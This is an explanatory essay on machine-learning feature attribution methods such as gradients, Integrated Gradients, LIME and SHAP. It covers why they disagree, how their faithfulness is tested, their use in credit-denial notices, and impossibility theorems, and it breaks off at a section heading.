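# Which feature attribution methods are reliable, in what sense and under what conditions, and how benchmarks can tell

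## What does a feature attribution say, and why do methods disagree?

A feature attribution gives each input of a machine-learning model a score for how much that input mattered to one prediction. Data scientists use them in medicine, finance, law and science, usually to check or explain models that are too complicated to read directly.

A model here is a function f that takes an input x, made up of d numbers called features, and returns an output f(x). For a bank, the features might be a loan applicant's income, age and existing debt, and the output the probability of default. In image models the features are usually pixels, and in text models they are words. Training adjusts the parameters inside f until its outputs fit a large set of past cases. A prediction is the trained model's output for one input. A neural network may have millions of parameters, and nobody can tell by looking at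 them why it gave one applicant a default probability of 0.8 and another 0.3.

An attribution method takes the model and the input and produces the scores φ₁ to φ_d. Researchers have proposed dozens of methods, which often produce different scores for the same model and input. A doctor or loan officer who sees two different sets of scores has no obvious way to choose between them.

### How the common methods compute their scores

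The simplest method is the gradient, the slope of the output with respect to each feature at the input x:

φᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

The gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ measures how fast the output changes when feature i changes very slightly and the other features stay fixed. Gradient × input multiplies this gradient by the feature's value, φᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ, which turns a rate of change into an amount.

In a neural network the slope can differ sharply between two almost identical inputs. SmoothGrad therefore averages the gradient over n copies of the input, each with a little random noise:

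φᵢ = (1/n) Σₖ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x + εₖ)

Here each εₖ is a draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and a small standard deviation.

Integrated Gradients also averages slopes, but along the straight line from a baseline x′ to the input. The baseline is a reference input, such as a black image or a row of zeros.

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The integral is the average slope along the path from x′ to x. Multiplying it by the change in feature i gives the amount of output that the method attributes to that feature.

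LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) needs no gradients. It draws sample points z near x, queries the model at each of them, and fits a linear function to the answers by choosing w₀ and w to minimise

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − w₀ − w·z)²

The weight π(z) shrinks as z moves away from the input x, so the fit is closest near x. The coefficients w are the attribution.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) treats the features as players in a team and divides the output among them by a rule that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. Let v(S) be the model's average output when the features in the set S keep their values from x and all the others take values from the baseline. The score of feature i is then

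φᵢ = Σ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i. In words, the features arrive one at a time in random order, and φᵢ is the average change in output when feature i arrives. An exact calculation needs v for all 2^d sets, which is more than a million for 20 features. KernelSHAP, the general-purpose version, estimates the scores from a sample of sets by weighted linear regression, while TreeSHAP exploits the structure of decision trees to compute them exactly.

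Three more methods are common for images. Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time with a neutral colour and records how far the output falls; on other data it replaces one feature at a time. RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation) covers random parts of the image thousands of times and scores each pixel by the average output when that pixel was visible. Grad-CAM works inside a convolutional network, a kind of neural network whose layers record where in the image various patterns occur. It takes these pattern maps from a late layer, weights each one by the average gradient of the output with respect to it, and adds them up. It then sets negative values to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the image, which gives a coarse heat map of regions.

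Integrated Gradients, SHAP, occlusion and RISE need a baseline, which is what they put in place of a missing feature. LIME needs one when it samples by switching parts of the input on and off, as it usually does for images and text, but not when it samples by adding noise to numerical features. The gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM use no baseline. Gradient × input has no explicit one but behaves as if its baseline were zero. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics behind these methods, lists the usual baselines: a vector of zeros, the average of the data, a random sample of training cases, or something suited to the type of data, such as a blurred copy of the image.

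An attribution method is complete if its attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output on the baseline. Integrated Gradients is complete because integrating the slopes along the line from the baseline to the input recovers the whole change in output. SHAP is complete because, whatever order the features are added in, the successive changes in output add up to the difference between the output with no features and the output with all of them. The gradient, SmoothGrad, LIME, occlusion, RISE and Grad-CAM are not generally complete. Gradient × input is complete for linear models with a baseline of zero, but not for most other models.

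### One prediction, two correct answers

Take the model f = 2x₁ + x₂, the input (1, 5) and the baseline (0, 0). The output is 7.

The gradient is (2, 1), since one more unit of x₁ adds 2 to the output and one more unit of x₂ adds 1. Gradient × input multiplies these slopes by the values 1 and 5 and gives (2, 5). Integrated Gradients also gives (2, 5), because the slopes are the same everywhere on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 5). For SHAP, the output is 0 with neither feature present, 2 with x₁ alone, 5 with x₂ alone and 7 with both. Adding x₁ raises the output by 2 and adding x₂ raises it by 5, in either order, so SHAP gives (2, 5) too.

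The most important feature is x₁ according to the gradient and x₂ according to the other methods, but none of them is wrong. The gradient, (2, 1), gives the slope for each feature, which is the change in output per unit of change in that feature, while the other methods' result, (2, 5), gives each feature's contribution to the output of 7. The slopes are needed to decide which feature to nudge, and the contributions to explain how the features add up to 7. The slopes also depend on the units of measurement. If x₂ is recorded in tenths, so that its value is 50 instead of 5, its slope falls from 1 to 0.1 while its contribution stays at 5.

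The methods differ more on a model whose features interact. Sarpong and Commey use f = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1), where the output is 1 but would be 0 if either feature were 0. The table shows this example beside the linear one, both with a baseline of (0, 0).

| Method | Needs a baseline | Completeness | 2x₁ + x₂ at (1, 5) | x₁x₂ at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | no | no | (2, 1) | (1, 1) |
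| SmoothGrad | no | no | (2, 1) | (1, 1) |
| LIME, with noise around the input | no | no | (2, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Gradient × input | zero, implicitly | for linear models | (2, 5) | (1, 1) |
| Occlusion | yes | no | (2, 5) | (1, 1) |
| Integrated Gradients | yes | yes | (2, 5) | (½, ½) |
| SHAP | yes | yes | (2, 5) | (½, ½) |

Occlusion gives each factor of the product full credit, because removing either one reduces the output to zero. The scores then add up to 2, which is twice the output. Integrated Gradients and SHAP split the credit evenly.

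The baseline matters as much as the method. When Sarpong and Commey move the baseline in the product example from (0, 0) to (1, 0), Integrated Gradients gives (0, 1) instead of (½, ½). The input no longer differs from the baseline in x₁, so x₁ gets no credit. Both attributions are correct relative to their own baselines.

SHAP also requires a choice about how to fill in missing features. The definition above draws them from the baseline, ignoring the values of the features that are present. A conditional variant draws them from the values that typically accompany the present features. Suppose that f = x₁ and that x₂ is always an exact copy of x₁, with an average of zero in the data. At the input (1, 1), the usual version gives (1, 0), since the model ignores x₂. The conditional variant gives (½, ½), since x₂ predicts the output as well as x₁ does. Both versions are called SHAP, but the usual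 one credits the features the model uses, while the conditional one credits the features that are informative about its output.

Software settings can also change which quantity a method's scores represent, so the method's name is not enough to identify the quantity. *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022), an open-source benchmark for attribution methods, runs Integrated Gradients without the final multiplication by the distance from the baseline. This version returns average slopes, so on the linear example it would give (2, 1) instead of (2, 5). LIME's coefficients for the same example change from (2, 1) to (2, 5) when it switches features on and off instead of adding noise.

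### How often methods disagree in practice

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named and measured disagreement between attribution methods in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They first interviewed 25 data scientists at three American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 said that they almost always run several methods on the same prediction, and 21 said that the methods had often disagreed. They mostly meant disagreements about rank and sign: different features at the top of the list (21 of the 25), opposite signs for the same feature (19), or the same top features in a different order (18). Twenty-four thought that the raw scores of different methods were not comparable, but they still expected the methods to agree on which features matter most. The linear example shows that methods can disagree even on this when they all work correctly.

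The researchers used the interviews to derive six measures of agreement between two attributions. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that the two attributions have in common. Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same rank in both attributions, sign agreement only if it has the same sign, and signed rank agreement only if both match. Rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement compare how the two attributions order a chosen set of features, which need not be the top ones.

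They then compared six methods: the gradient, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, LIME and KernelSHAP. They used two tabular datasets, COMPAS (seven features for each of 4,937 criminal defendants) and German Credit (twenty features for each of 1,000 loan applicants), along with news sentences from AG News and photographs from ImageNet. The models ranged from logistic regression and decision trees to neural networks, though the four gradient-based methods cannot run on trees.

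On the COMPAS data with a neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated feature rankings for some defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on German Credit. On the news sentences, rank agreement on the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs. On photographs, the result depended on the size of the features. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole segments of the image, had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001, and other pairs of gradient-based methods had similarly low correlations.

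Some of these figures should be compared with chance. On COMPAS, which has seven features, two random rankings would share 71% of their top five on average and never less than 60%, so high feature agreement is weak evidence that two methods agree. For the news sentences, which average about 44 words, chance would give a feature agreement of 0.25 and a rank agreement of about 0.02. The gradient and gradient × input reached a feature agreement of 0.61 there, so they picked out many of the same words. The rank agreement was low partly because it requires words to have exactly the same position in both rankings, which is a strict test for a long list.

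Krishna and colleagues showed another 25 data scientists five pairs of attributions each for COMPAS predictions. The participants judged that the two attributions mostly or completely disagreed in 68% of cases. The researchers also asked which attribution they would rely on and why. A third of the reasons concerned the method's theory or publication date, with newer papers preferred. Another third concerned which attribution better matched the participant's intuition, and 23% cited the view that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. In 38% of cases, participants would not commit to either attribution. One participant who would not commit gave arguably the best answer in the study, that the choice depends on whether one wants a comparison with a baseline individual or a description of the model's local behaviour.

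Fourteen of the participants had seen methods disagree in their own work. Seven settled the disagreement by personal rules of thumb, such as a favourite method or a well-documented software package. Five had no way to settle it, and two used a quantitative measure of how well the attribution fits the model. The numbers are small and self-reported. Still, none of the common reasons involves checking the attribution against the model. Going by intuition is the most worrying, because an attribution can look convincing while misdescribing what the model does. It would also lead a user to reject a correct attribution that exposes an unexpected flaw.

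### Different questions or wrong answers

Some methods disagree because they compute different quantities, such as a slope and a contribution, or a contribution relative to zero and one relative to the average applicant. Other disagreements are due to error. If two programs are meant to compute SHAP scores for the same model, input and baseline, with the same treatment of missing features, and they return different numbers, at least one of them is wrong. KernelSHAP, for example, can return wrong scores when it samples too few sets of features.

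Krishna and colleagues' results on tabular data show clear signs that some of the disagreement comes from methods measuring different things. Across all their models, measures and values of k on COMPAS, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but both methods in the first pair disagreed strongly with both in the second. This is the same split between slopes and contributions as in the linear example. It appeared even for logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum of the features through a fixed curve. For that model, the gradient ranks the features exactly by their weights, and Integrated Gradients ranks them exactly by weight times distance from the baseline, so error in the rankings can't explain the disagreement. Sampling noise is also an unlikely explanation on the tabular data, because the researchers increased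 the number of samples until the attributions stopped changing noticeably.

Krishna and colleagues found that methods disagreed at least as much for the neural network as for logistic regression. They suggest that a complex model is harder to approximate, so different methods make different errors. This may be true, but their data cannot confirm it, because agreement between two methods does not establish whether either is right. Correct methods can also disagree more when a model has more interactions. For f = x₁x₂² at (1, 1), with a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives (⅓, ⅔) and SHAP gives (½, ½). Both satisfy completeness, and they differ only in how they divide credit between the features.

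It can be hard to tell the two causes apart from the scores alone, as a published example shows. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, applied four methods to a neural network's prediction that one patient had diabetes. SHAP gave the patient's body mass index a negative score, as evidence against diabetes, and Integrated Gradients gave it a positive one. These scores could both be correct if one is a contribution and the other a slope. Suppose that a higher body mass index always raises the model's output, and that this patient's index is below the baseline. The contribution is then negative and the slope positive. Rawal and colleagues generated the attributions for their main experiments with OpenXAI, whose version of Integrated Gradients returns average slopes. If the diabetes example used the same settings, this could explain the opposite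 signs.

Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two conflicting attributions is correct is usually ill-posed, because it amounts to asking which mathematical assumptions one prefers. They recommend that every study report its baseline and other choices along with the scores. This is sound advice for researchers, but it does not fully help the loan officer, who may receive the answer to a question she didn't ask. If she asks what made up an applicant's risk score of 7 and the software gives her the gradient, (2, 1), she will name the wrong feature. Once the question is fixed, then, an attribution can be wrong even if it was computed correctly.

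Taking a vote among methods cannot replace that step, and neither can training a model so that the methods agree. In the table above, three methods put x₁ first in the linear example and four put x₂ first, and adding another variant of the gradient would tie the vote without adding any evidence. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes adding agreement between methods to a model's training objective, so that developers can control how much the methods disagree on the finished model. The paper takes no position on whether the resulting attributions are right, and treats them as one signal among several for checking a model. Such training may spare users some confusion, but two methods can agree and still both answer a different question from the user's.

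### The open question

The disagreement study ended by calling for principled measures that would let practitioners tell reliable explanations from unreliable ones. Agarwal and colleagues, two of whom had worked on that study, cited it as the origin of what they called one of the biggest open questions in explainable AI: which methods are effective, by "which notions of reliability and under what conditions"? Their notions of reliability include faithfulness (how accurately an attribution reflects what the model does) and stability (how little it changes under slight changes such as noise in the input).

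They proposed systematic, reproducible benchmarking as a first step towards an answer. Earlier studies had shown that particular methods fail in particular ways, but often through small experiments or by inspecting a few pictures. One such study found that several gradient-based attributions for images of handwritten digits changed when the images were altered very slightly, but nobody could say whether the same held for a credit model. Researchers also used different data, models and measures, often without sharing code, so their results were hard to compare. A benchmark fixes the data, models and measures, and lets anyone rerun the comparison. It also has to define what counts as a correct attribution. In the linear example, the gradient returns (2, 1) and SHAP returns (2, 5), so a benchmark that treats one of these as the right answer will give the other method a lower score.

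## What can it mean for an attribution to be reliable?

An attribution can be reliable in at least four senses. It can be faithful to the model. It can be stable under slight changes to the input, the method's settings or the training run. It can be as good for one group of people as for another, which Agarwal and colleagues call fairness. It can also help someone with an end task, such as finding out whether a model relies on a watermark. None of these properties guarantees any of the others.

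### Four separate properties

Researchers test faithfulness far more often than usefulness. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), which calls for clearer goals before new methods, used a language model to classify 617 papers on explainable AI from three leading machine-learning conferences. About 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness, and 11% included a user study. Only 11% formally defined what they wanted an explanation to achieve.

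Stability is easy to achieve without faithfulness. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) points out that the most stable attribution is a constant one, which gives the same scores for every input and so carries no information about any of them. The gradient can describe a model's slope exactly and still be unstable wherever that slope changes sharply. The two properties do not always conflict, however. The paper found that moderate averaging of an attribution over nearby inputs usually improved both.

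Equal quality across groups matters because an overall average can hide a failure in one group. If a credit model's attributions are accurate for men but little better than random scores for women, rejected women receive less accurate reasons than rejected men. OpenXAI checks for this by averaging a measure of faithfulness or stability within each group and comparing the averages. A gap of zero is desirable only if the quality is high, since a method that is equally poor for every group also has no gap.

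A faithful attribution can be useful for one task and misleading for another. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure varies with age, so an accurate model may use the patient's age to work out how unusual the pressure is. Changing the age then changes the output, so a faithful attribution will give age a nonzero score. A doctor who concluded that age affects the disease would be wrong. The paper calls a feature like age a suppressor, meaning that it carries no information about the outcome by itself but helps the model remove noise from another feature. The same problem affects audits for discrimination. A hiring model might give weight to a protected attribute such as sex to cancel its influence on other features, and the scores alone would not reveal this.

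*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) examines text models with two parts, a selector that picks out a few words and a predictor that sees only those words. The selected words are a faithful explanation by the usual standard, because nothing else reaches the predictor. But the selector could determine the answer itself and encode it in the positions of the words it selects, for example by choosing words near the start of the text for one answer and near the end for the other. Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier to guess such models' decisions from these positions alone. For IMDB film reviews it was right up to 69% of the time, against 50% by chance, though for one model it reached only 54%. This shows that the positions carried information about the decisions, but not that the predictors used it. If a predictor did use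 it, a user who read the selected words for their meaning might learn little about how the model decided.

### Why plausibility is not on the list

Plausibility is how convincing an attribution looks to people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that researchers should evaluate it separately from faithfulness, and that confusing the two is dangerous. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation for it. An explanation that looked like nonsense would make the judge wary, but one that is convincing and wrong about the model may lead her to rely on a prediction she would have questioned had she known its real basis.

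They also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation. Someone who already knew how the model reached its prediction would not need the explanation, and someone who does not know can only compare it with how a person would have decided. Comparing attributions with words or image regions experts have marked has the same flaw, since the experts mark what the model should use. When a model makes a mistake for a bad reason, a faithful attribution should differ from the experts' marks. Haufe and colleagues add that a model may use a real pattern that no expert yet knows about, so an expert could also reject a correct attribution of a correct prediction.

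*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people marked the supporting words or sentences, shows that a method can do well on one of the two properties and poorly on the other. On multiple-choice commonsense questions, LIME was less plausible than random scores, matching the human marks at 0.54 against 0.59, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Attention weights, which a network uses internally to combine information from different words, matched the marks slightly better than random scores, at 0.61. But removing the words that LIME ranked highest lowered the model's confidence in its answer by 0.22 on average, compared with 0.08 for attention and 0.07 for random scores.

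Even an improvement in people's decisions is not evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would trust the predictions with sensible-looking highlights, ignore the others and make better decisions, although every highlight misdescribes the model. The highlights would help users decide when to trust a prediction, but not find out why the model made it. Usefulness is therefore a separate property from faithfulness, and researchers must measure it on the task in question.

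Comparing explanations with expert opinion is nevertheless common. Moshkovitz and colleagues ran a small survey of 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Fifteen had compared explanations with expert knowledge, 12 had used quantitative measures, and eight had either not checked faithfulness or assumed it. Fifteen said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality.

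### Three tests of faithfulness

Setting plausibility aside does not leave a single definition of faithfulness. Three widely used tests show how far the definitions differ.

Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced, treats an attribution φ as a forecast. It subtracts a random change I from the input and compares the resulting fall in the output with the fall that the attribution predicts:

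infidelity = E[(φ·I − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

Here φ·I is the sum of each feature's score times the change in that feature, and E is the average over the random changes. A lower value is better, and zero means every forecast was exact.

DeYoung and colleagues defined the other two tests for a set R of selected features, which for an attribution are usually the few with the highest scores. With f as the probability of the class that the model originally predicted,

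sufficiency = f(x) − f(only R)

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

Sufficiency is the drop in the model's confidence when its input contains only the selected features, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness is the drop when those features are removed, so higher is better.

Suppose a model scores a film review 0.9 if it contains "excellent", "superb" or both, and 0.1 if it contains neither. For a review that contains both words, an explanation that selects only "excellent" has a perfect sufficiency of 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, because that word alone keeps the score at 0.9. Its comprehensiveness is also 0, the same as for an irrelevant word such as "the", because the score stays at 0.9 when "excellent" is removed and "superb" remains. Selecting both words gives a sufficiency of 0 and a comprehensiveness of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Whether "excellent" alone is a good explanation depends on whether the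 reader wants enough evidence for the prediction or all of it.

Infidelity can rank occlusion and SHAP in opposite orders on the same review, depending on the perturbation I. With each word coded as 1 when present and 0 when absent, occlusion gives the two words scores of (0, 0) and SHAP gives (0.4, 0.4). If the perturbation removes one word at a time, the output never changes, so occlusion has an infidelity of 0 and SHAP has one of 0.4² = 0.16. If it removes both words together, the output falls by 0.8. This equals the sum of SHAP's scores, so SHAP has an infidelity of 0, while occlusion has one of 0.8² = 0.64. If it sometimes removes one word and sometimes both, no attribution can have an infidelity of 0, because each score would have to be 0 and the two would have to sum to 0.8.

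Yeh and colleagues proved a general version of this result. If the perturbation I is a tiny change to one feature, the gradient has the lowest infidelity. If I instead sets one feature at a time to zero, the attribution with the lowest infidelity, multiplied by the input, is occlusion. If I removes random sets of features with a particular weighting, that product is SHAP. The choice of I therefore largely determines which method scores best on infidelity.

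Because infidelity multiplies each attribution by the change in its feature, it can also score slopes better than contributions that are just as correct. In the earlier example f = 2x₁ + x₂, with the input (1, 5) and a baseline of zero, moving to the baseline lowers the output by 7. For the slopes (2, 1), the formula predicts a drop of 2·1 + 1·5 = 7, so the infidelity is zero. For the contributions (2, 5), it predicts 2·1 + 5·5 = 27, so the infidelity is 400. Yeh and colleagues therefore recommend adjusting the formula and comparing attributions only with others of the same kind.

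### How tests can reverse a ranking

In the review example, sufficiency and comprehensiveness each give tied scores to some selections that the other scores differently, but they never rank two selections in opposite orders. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) study such reversals in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. They call two tests rank-non-equivalent if, for some model, input and pair of explanations a and b, one test scores a as more faithful than b and the other scores b as more faithful than a.

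They use a single model with four on-off features to prove that no two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness are rank-equivalent. The model's output is 20 when all four features are on. Removing features 1, 2, 3 and 4 one at a time lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The table gives the results for three attributions. Infidelity is calculated by removing one feature at a time, while sufficiency and comprehensiveness are applied to the top two features.

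| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution scores best on one test. The attribution (12, 3, 2, 1) matches the four single-feature drops exactly, so its infidelity is zero. But features 1 and 2 alone produce an output of only 1, so this attribution does worst on sufficiency. Removing features 3 and 4 leaves only those two features and lowers the output by 19, so (2, 1, 4, 3) scores best on comprehensiveness. The model is not especially odd, since turning on a feature never lowers its output, and the calculations have no sampling error. The proof shows that reversals are possible, though not how common they are in real models.

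To locate the source of such conflicts, Shanklin and colleagues describe a faithfulness test by three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a favourable response from the model, and how to combine the results. Written out,

faithfulness = A[ℓ(ω)], with ω drawn from ν

where ν is the distribution of comparisons ω, ℓ assesses the model's response to each one, and A combines the assessments, usually by averaging. They rewrite eight published tests in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. Four are in the table below, and the rest include OpenXAI's prediction-gap tests, which add noise to important or unimportant features.

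| Test | Comparison | Favourable response | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | input after a random change | output changes as the attribution predicts | average |
| Faithfulness correlation | input with a random set of features at baseline | output falls more for sets with higher total scores | correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | input without the selected features | output falls | single comparison |
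| Sufficiency | selected features only | output stays high | single comparison |

The scheme covers only tests that compare a fixed model's outputs on different inputs, so it excludes tests that retrain the model after removing features.

### The case of credit-denial notices

Shanklin and colleagues apply the scheme to a setting where faithfulness has legal consequences. A US lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the "principal reasons". The official interpretation of the rules requires these reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", but prescribes no method for choosing them. Congress wanted this disclosure to discourage discrimination, by making lenders state their grounds, and to help applicants improve their applications or correct errors.

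In 2022, researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for writing such notices. The procedure groups related features into factors, such as credit history, and uses an approved applicant's profile as the baseline. Each applicant's score is the log-odds of default, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of default to the probability of repayment. SHAP divides the difference between the recipient's score and the approved applicant's score among the factors, and the notice names the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues show that this procedure amounts to choosing the notice that does best on a version of faithfulness correlation. They then ask which parts of that test can be justified by the purpose of the notice.

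They find good reasons for a baseline close to the approval threshold. The notice has to explain why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, and an applicant learns more from a comparison with someone who barely qualified than with someone who qualified easily. The bank's procedure allows such a baseline, although its published illustration uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each feature. The official interpretation partly supports a baseline near the threshold, since one of its two example methods compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score, but the other uses the average of all applicants. The case for it therefore rests more on the purpose of the notice than on the rules.

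How to treat interactions remains an open question. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise an applicant's log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. SHAP splits the joint effect equally, giving each feature 2, so a notice that lists two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either named factor. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

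Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would fix this case but fail when either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty. Correcting one problem then leaves the penalty in place, so neither factor gets any credit, as with "excellent" and "superb" in the earlier review. Shanklin and colleagues narrow the options for a lender but do not offer a rule that handles both cases. They leave the choice of favourable response and the method of combining results for future work.

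### An incomplete definition or bad measurements?

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement until it is specified for a particular use. An explanation can be accurate only if it has a definite meaning, and a highlighted word is ambiguous. A reader who sees "excellent" highlighted might think that the prediction depends on this word, which is false, or that the word is enough for the prediction, which is true. Jacovi and Goldberg had already called the requirement "vague and incomplete" in their paper on selected words, and proposed completing it with what users take an explanation to mean. Haufe and colleagues also expect different uses to need different definitions of correctness.

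Another possibility is that some tests are bad measurements. *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover, 2024) checked existing tests on decision trees, which are simple enough that the researchers could write down explanations they considered perfect. A good test should give these explanations a perfect score. On datasets of 52,000 images, even the best test was 30% away from the expected value, and the paper concludes that current tests are not reliable enough for real use.

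This is a serious warning, but a decision tree does not by itself determine what a perfect explanation is. The review model could be a tree that checks for "excellent" first and for "superb" only if "excellent" is missing. For a review with both words, the tree checks only "excellent", so that word could reasonably count as the perfect explanation, and comprehensiveness would give it a score of zero. For a tree that checks for "superb" first, the perfect explanation would be "superb", even though the two trees make the same prediction for every possible review and no test based only on outputs can distinguish them.

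The trees also show a limit of the argument by Shanklin and colleagues, who say that the tests they studied all judge accuracy against the model's outputs and differ only in how they do so. But their scheme includes only tests of this kind. Someone who wants an explanation to describe the steps inside the model disagrees with them about the standard itself.

Chan and colleagues (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, propose a check that requires less agreement about the right answer. They define a test's diagnosticity as the probability that it ranks the more faithful of two explanations higher. Since nobody knows the true reasons for a neural network's prediction, they use random explanations as the less faithful ones. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) reports that sufficiency and comprehensiveness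 did better than the other tests. A test that cannot tell an attribution from random scores is a bad measure of faithfulness, however faithfulness is defined. Passing is a low bar, though, and the four-feature example shows that two tests with high diagnosticity can still rank attributions in opposite orders.

Both accounts are probably right about some conflicts, just as attribution methods disagree partly because they measure different things and partly because of error. If two tests still disagree about a known model when both are calculated exactly, better measurement won't reconcile them. Some cases are harder to classify. For example, deleting words can create an out-of-distribution input, so the output may fall because the text is strange rather than because those words are missing. Shanklin and colleagues accept that the choice of replacement for a missing feature can be part of the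 definition in one setting and a source of error in another.

Allowing a different test for each use also lets a developer try many tests and report the one that favours a new method. Haufe and colleagues propose that researchers find out what users need to know and state it as a formal requirement before designing a method. Moshkovitz and colleagues would also require evidence that a test's scores predict how well people perform the task before anyone uses the test in place of a study with people.

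## When can an attribution provably answer a question about the model?

Suppose a loan applicant wants to know whether a higher credit score would raise the model's estimate of her chance of repaying. The question concerns the model's output at inputs near hers, so anyone with access to the model could check the answer. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, later published in *PNAS*), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved that for sufficiently flexible models, no method of answering such questions from SHAP or Integrated Gradients scores alone is guaranteed to do better than random guessing.

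### The question as a hypothesis test

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's question as a choice between two hypotheses about the model f. They fix an input x, a feature j and a distance δ, and consider how the output changes as feature j moves between xⱼ − δ and xⱼ + δ while the other features stay the same. For the applicant, the null hypothesis is that raising the feature raises the output on average, and the alternative is that it does not. This is a simple version of recourse, which means finding changes that would get a person a better decision. A user may also want to know whether a model relies on something it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray. The null hypothesis is then that changing the watermark does not change the output, and the alternative is that the output changes by at least some amount ε.

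The user sees the attribution φ and rejects the null hypothesis with probability h(φ). Two numbers describe how good her decision rule h is:

specificity = the lowest value of 1 − h(φ) among models for which the null hypothesis is true

sensitivity = the lowest value of h(φ) among models for which the alternative is true

Taking the lowest value means that the rule has to work for every model the user considers possible. Statisticians set the same standard for ordinary tests when they limit the rate of false positives whatever the truth is. A perfect rule has a specificity and a sensitivity of 1. If a user ignores the attribution and guesses, specificity equals 1 − sensitivity. For example, tossing a coin gives 0.5 on both, and always rejecting gives a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0.

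### Two models with the same attribution

The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus the average output on the baseline. It is linear here if, for any model without interactions, f = f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d), feature j gets the same score it would get if fⱼ were the whole model.

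Bilodeau and colleagues make two assumptions. One is that part of the baseline lies outside the range from xⱼ − δ to xⱼ + δ. A black image usually meets this condition, and so does a training set with a single case outside the range. The other is that the class of possible models is rich enough. For each local behaviour that the user wants to tell apart, it must include models that behave this way within the range and follow straight lines outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size can do this, because the common ReLU type computes functions made of linear pieces. Under these assumptions, every decision rule based on a complete and linear method has

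specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

which is no better than guessing.

The proof constructs two models that behave differently near the input but receive the same attribution. For example, suppose both models have a single feature, the input is x = 2, the baseline is 0 and the range of interest is 1 to 3.

| | Output for x from 0 to 1 | Output for x from 1 to 3 | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Output at 3 |
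|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3x | x + 2 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Model B | 5x | 6 − x | 0 | 4 | 3 |

Any complete method gives the feature a score of 4 − 0 = 4 in both models, but raising x from 2 to 3 raises the output of model A and lowers that of model B. A user who sees only the score and the prediction cannot tell the models apart, because both values are 4 in each model. If she rejects the null hypothesis with probability h(4), her specificity is at most 1 − h(4) because of model A and her sensitivity is at most h(4) because of model B, so the two add up to at most 1.

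The general proof follows the same steps. For any two local behaviours, we can tilt the line outside the range until the average output on the baseline gives both the same score. The argument extends to models with many features because, by linearity, the score of feature j depends only on fⱼ.

Models that behave identically near the input can also receive different scores. If model A stayed at 3 for all x below 1 instead of falling to 0, nothing would change near x = 2, but the score would drop from 4 to 1.

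### What the theorem covers

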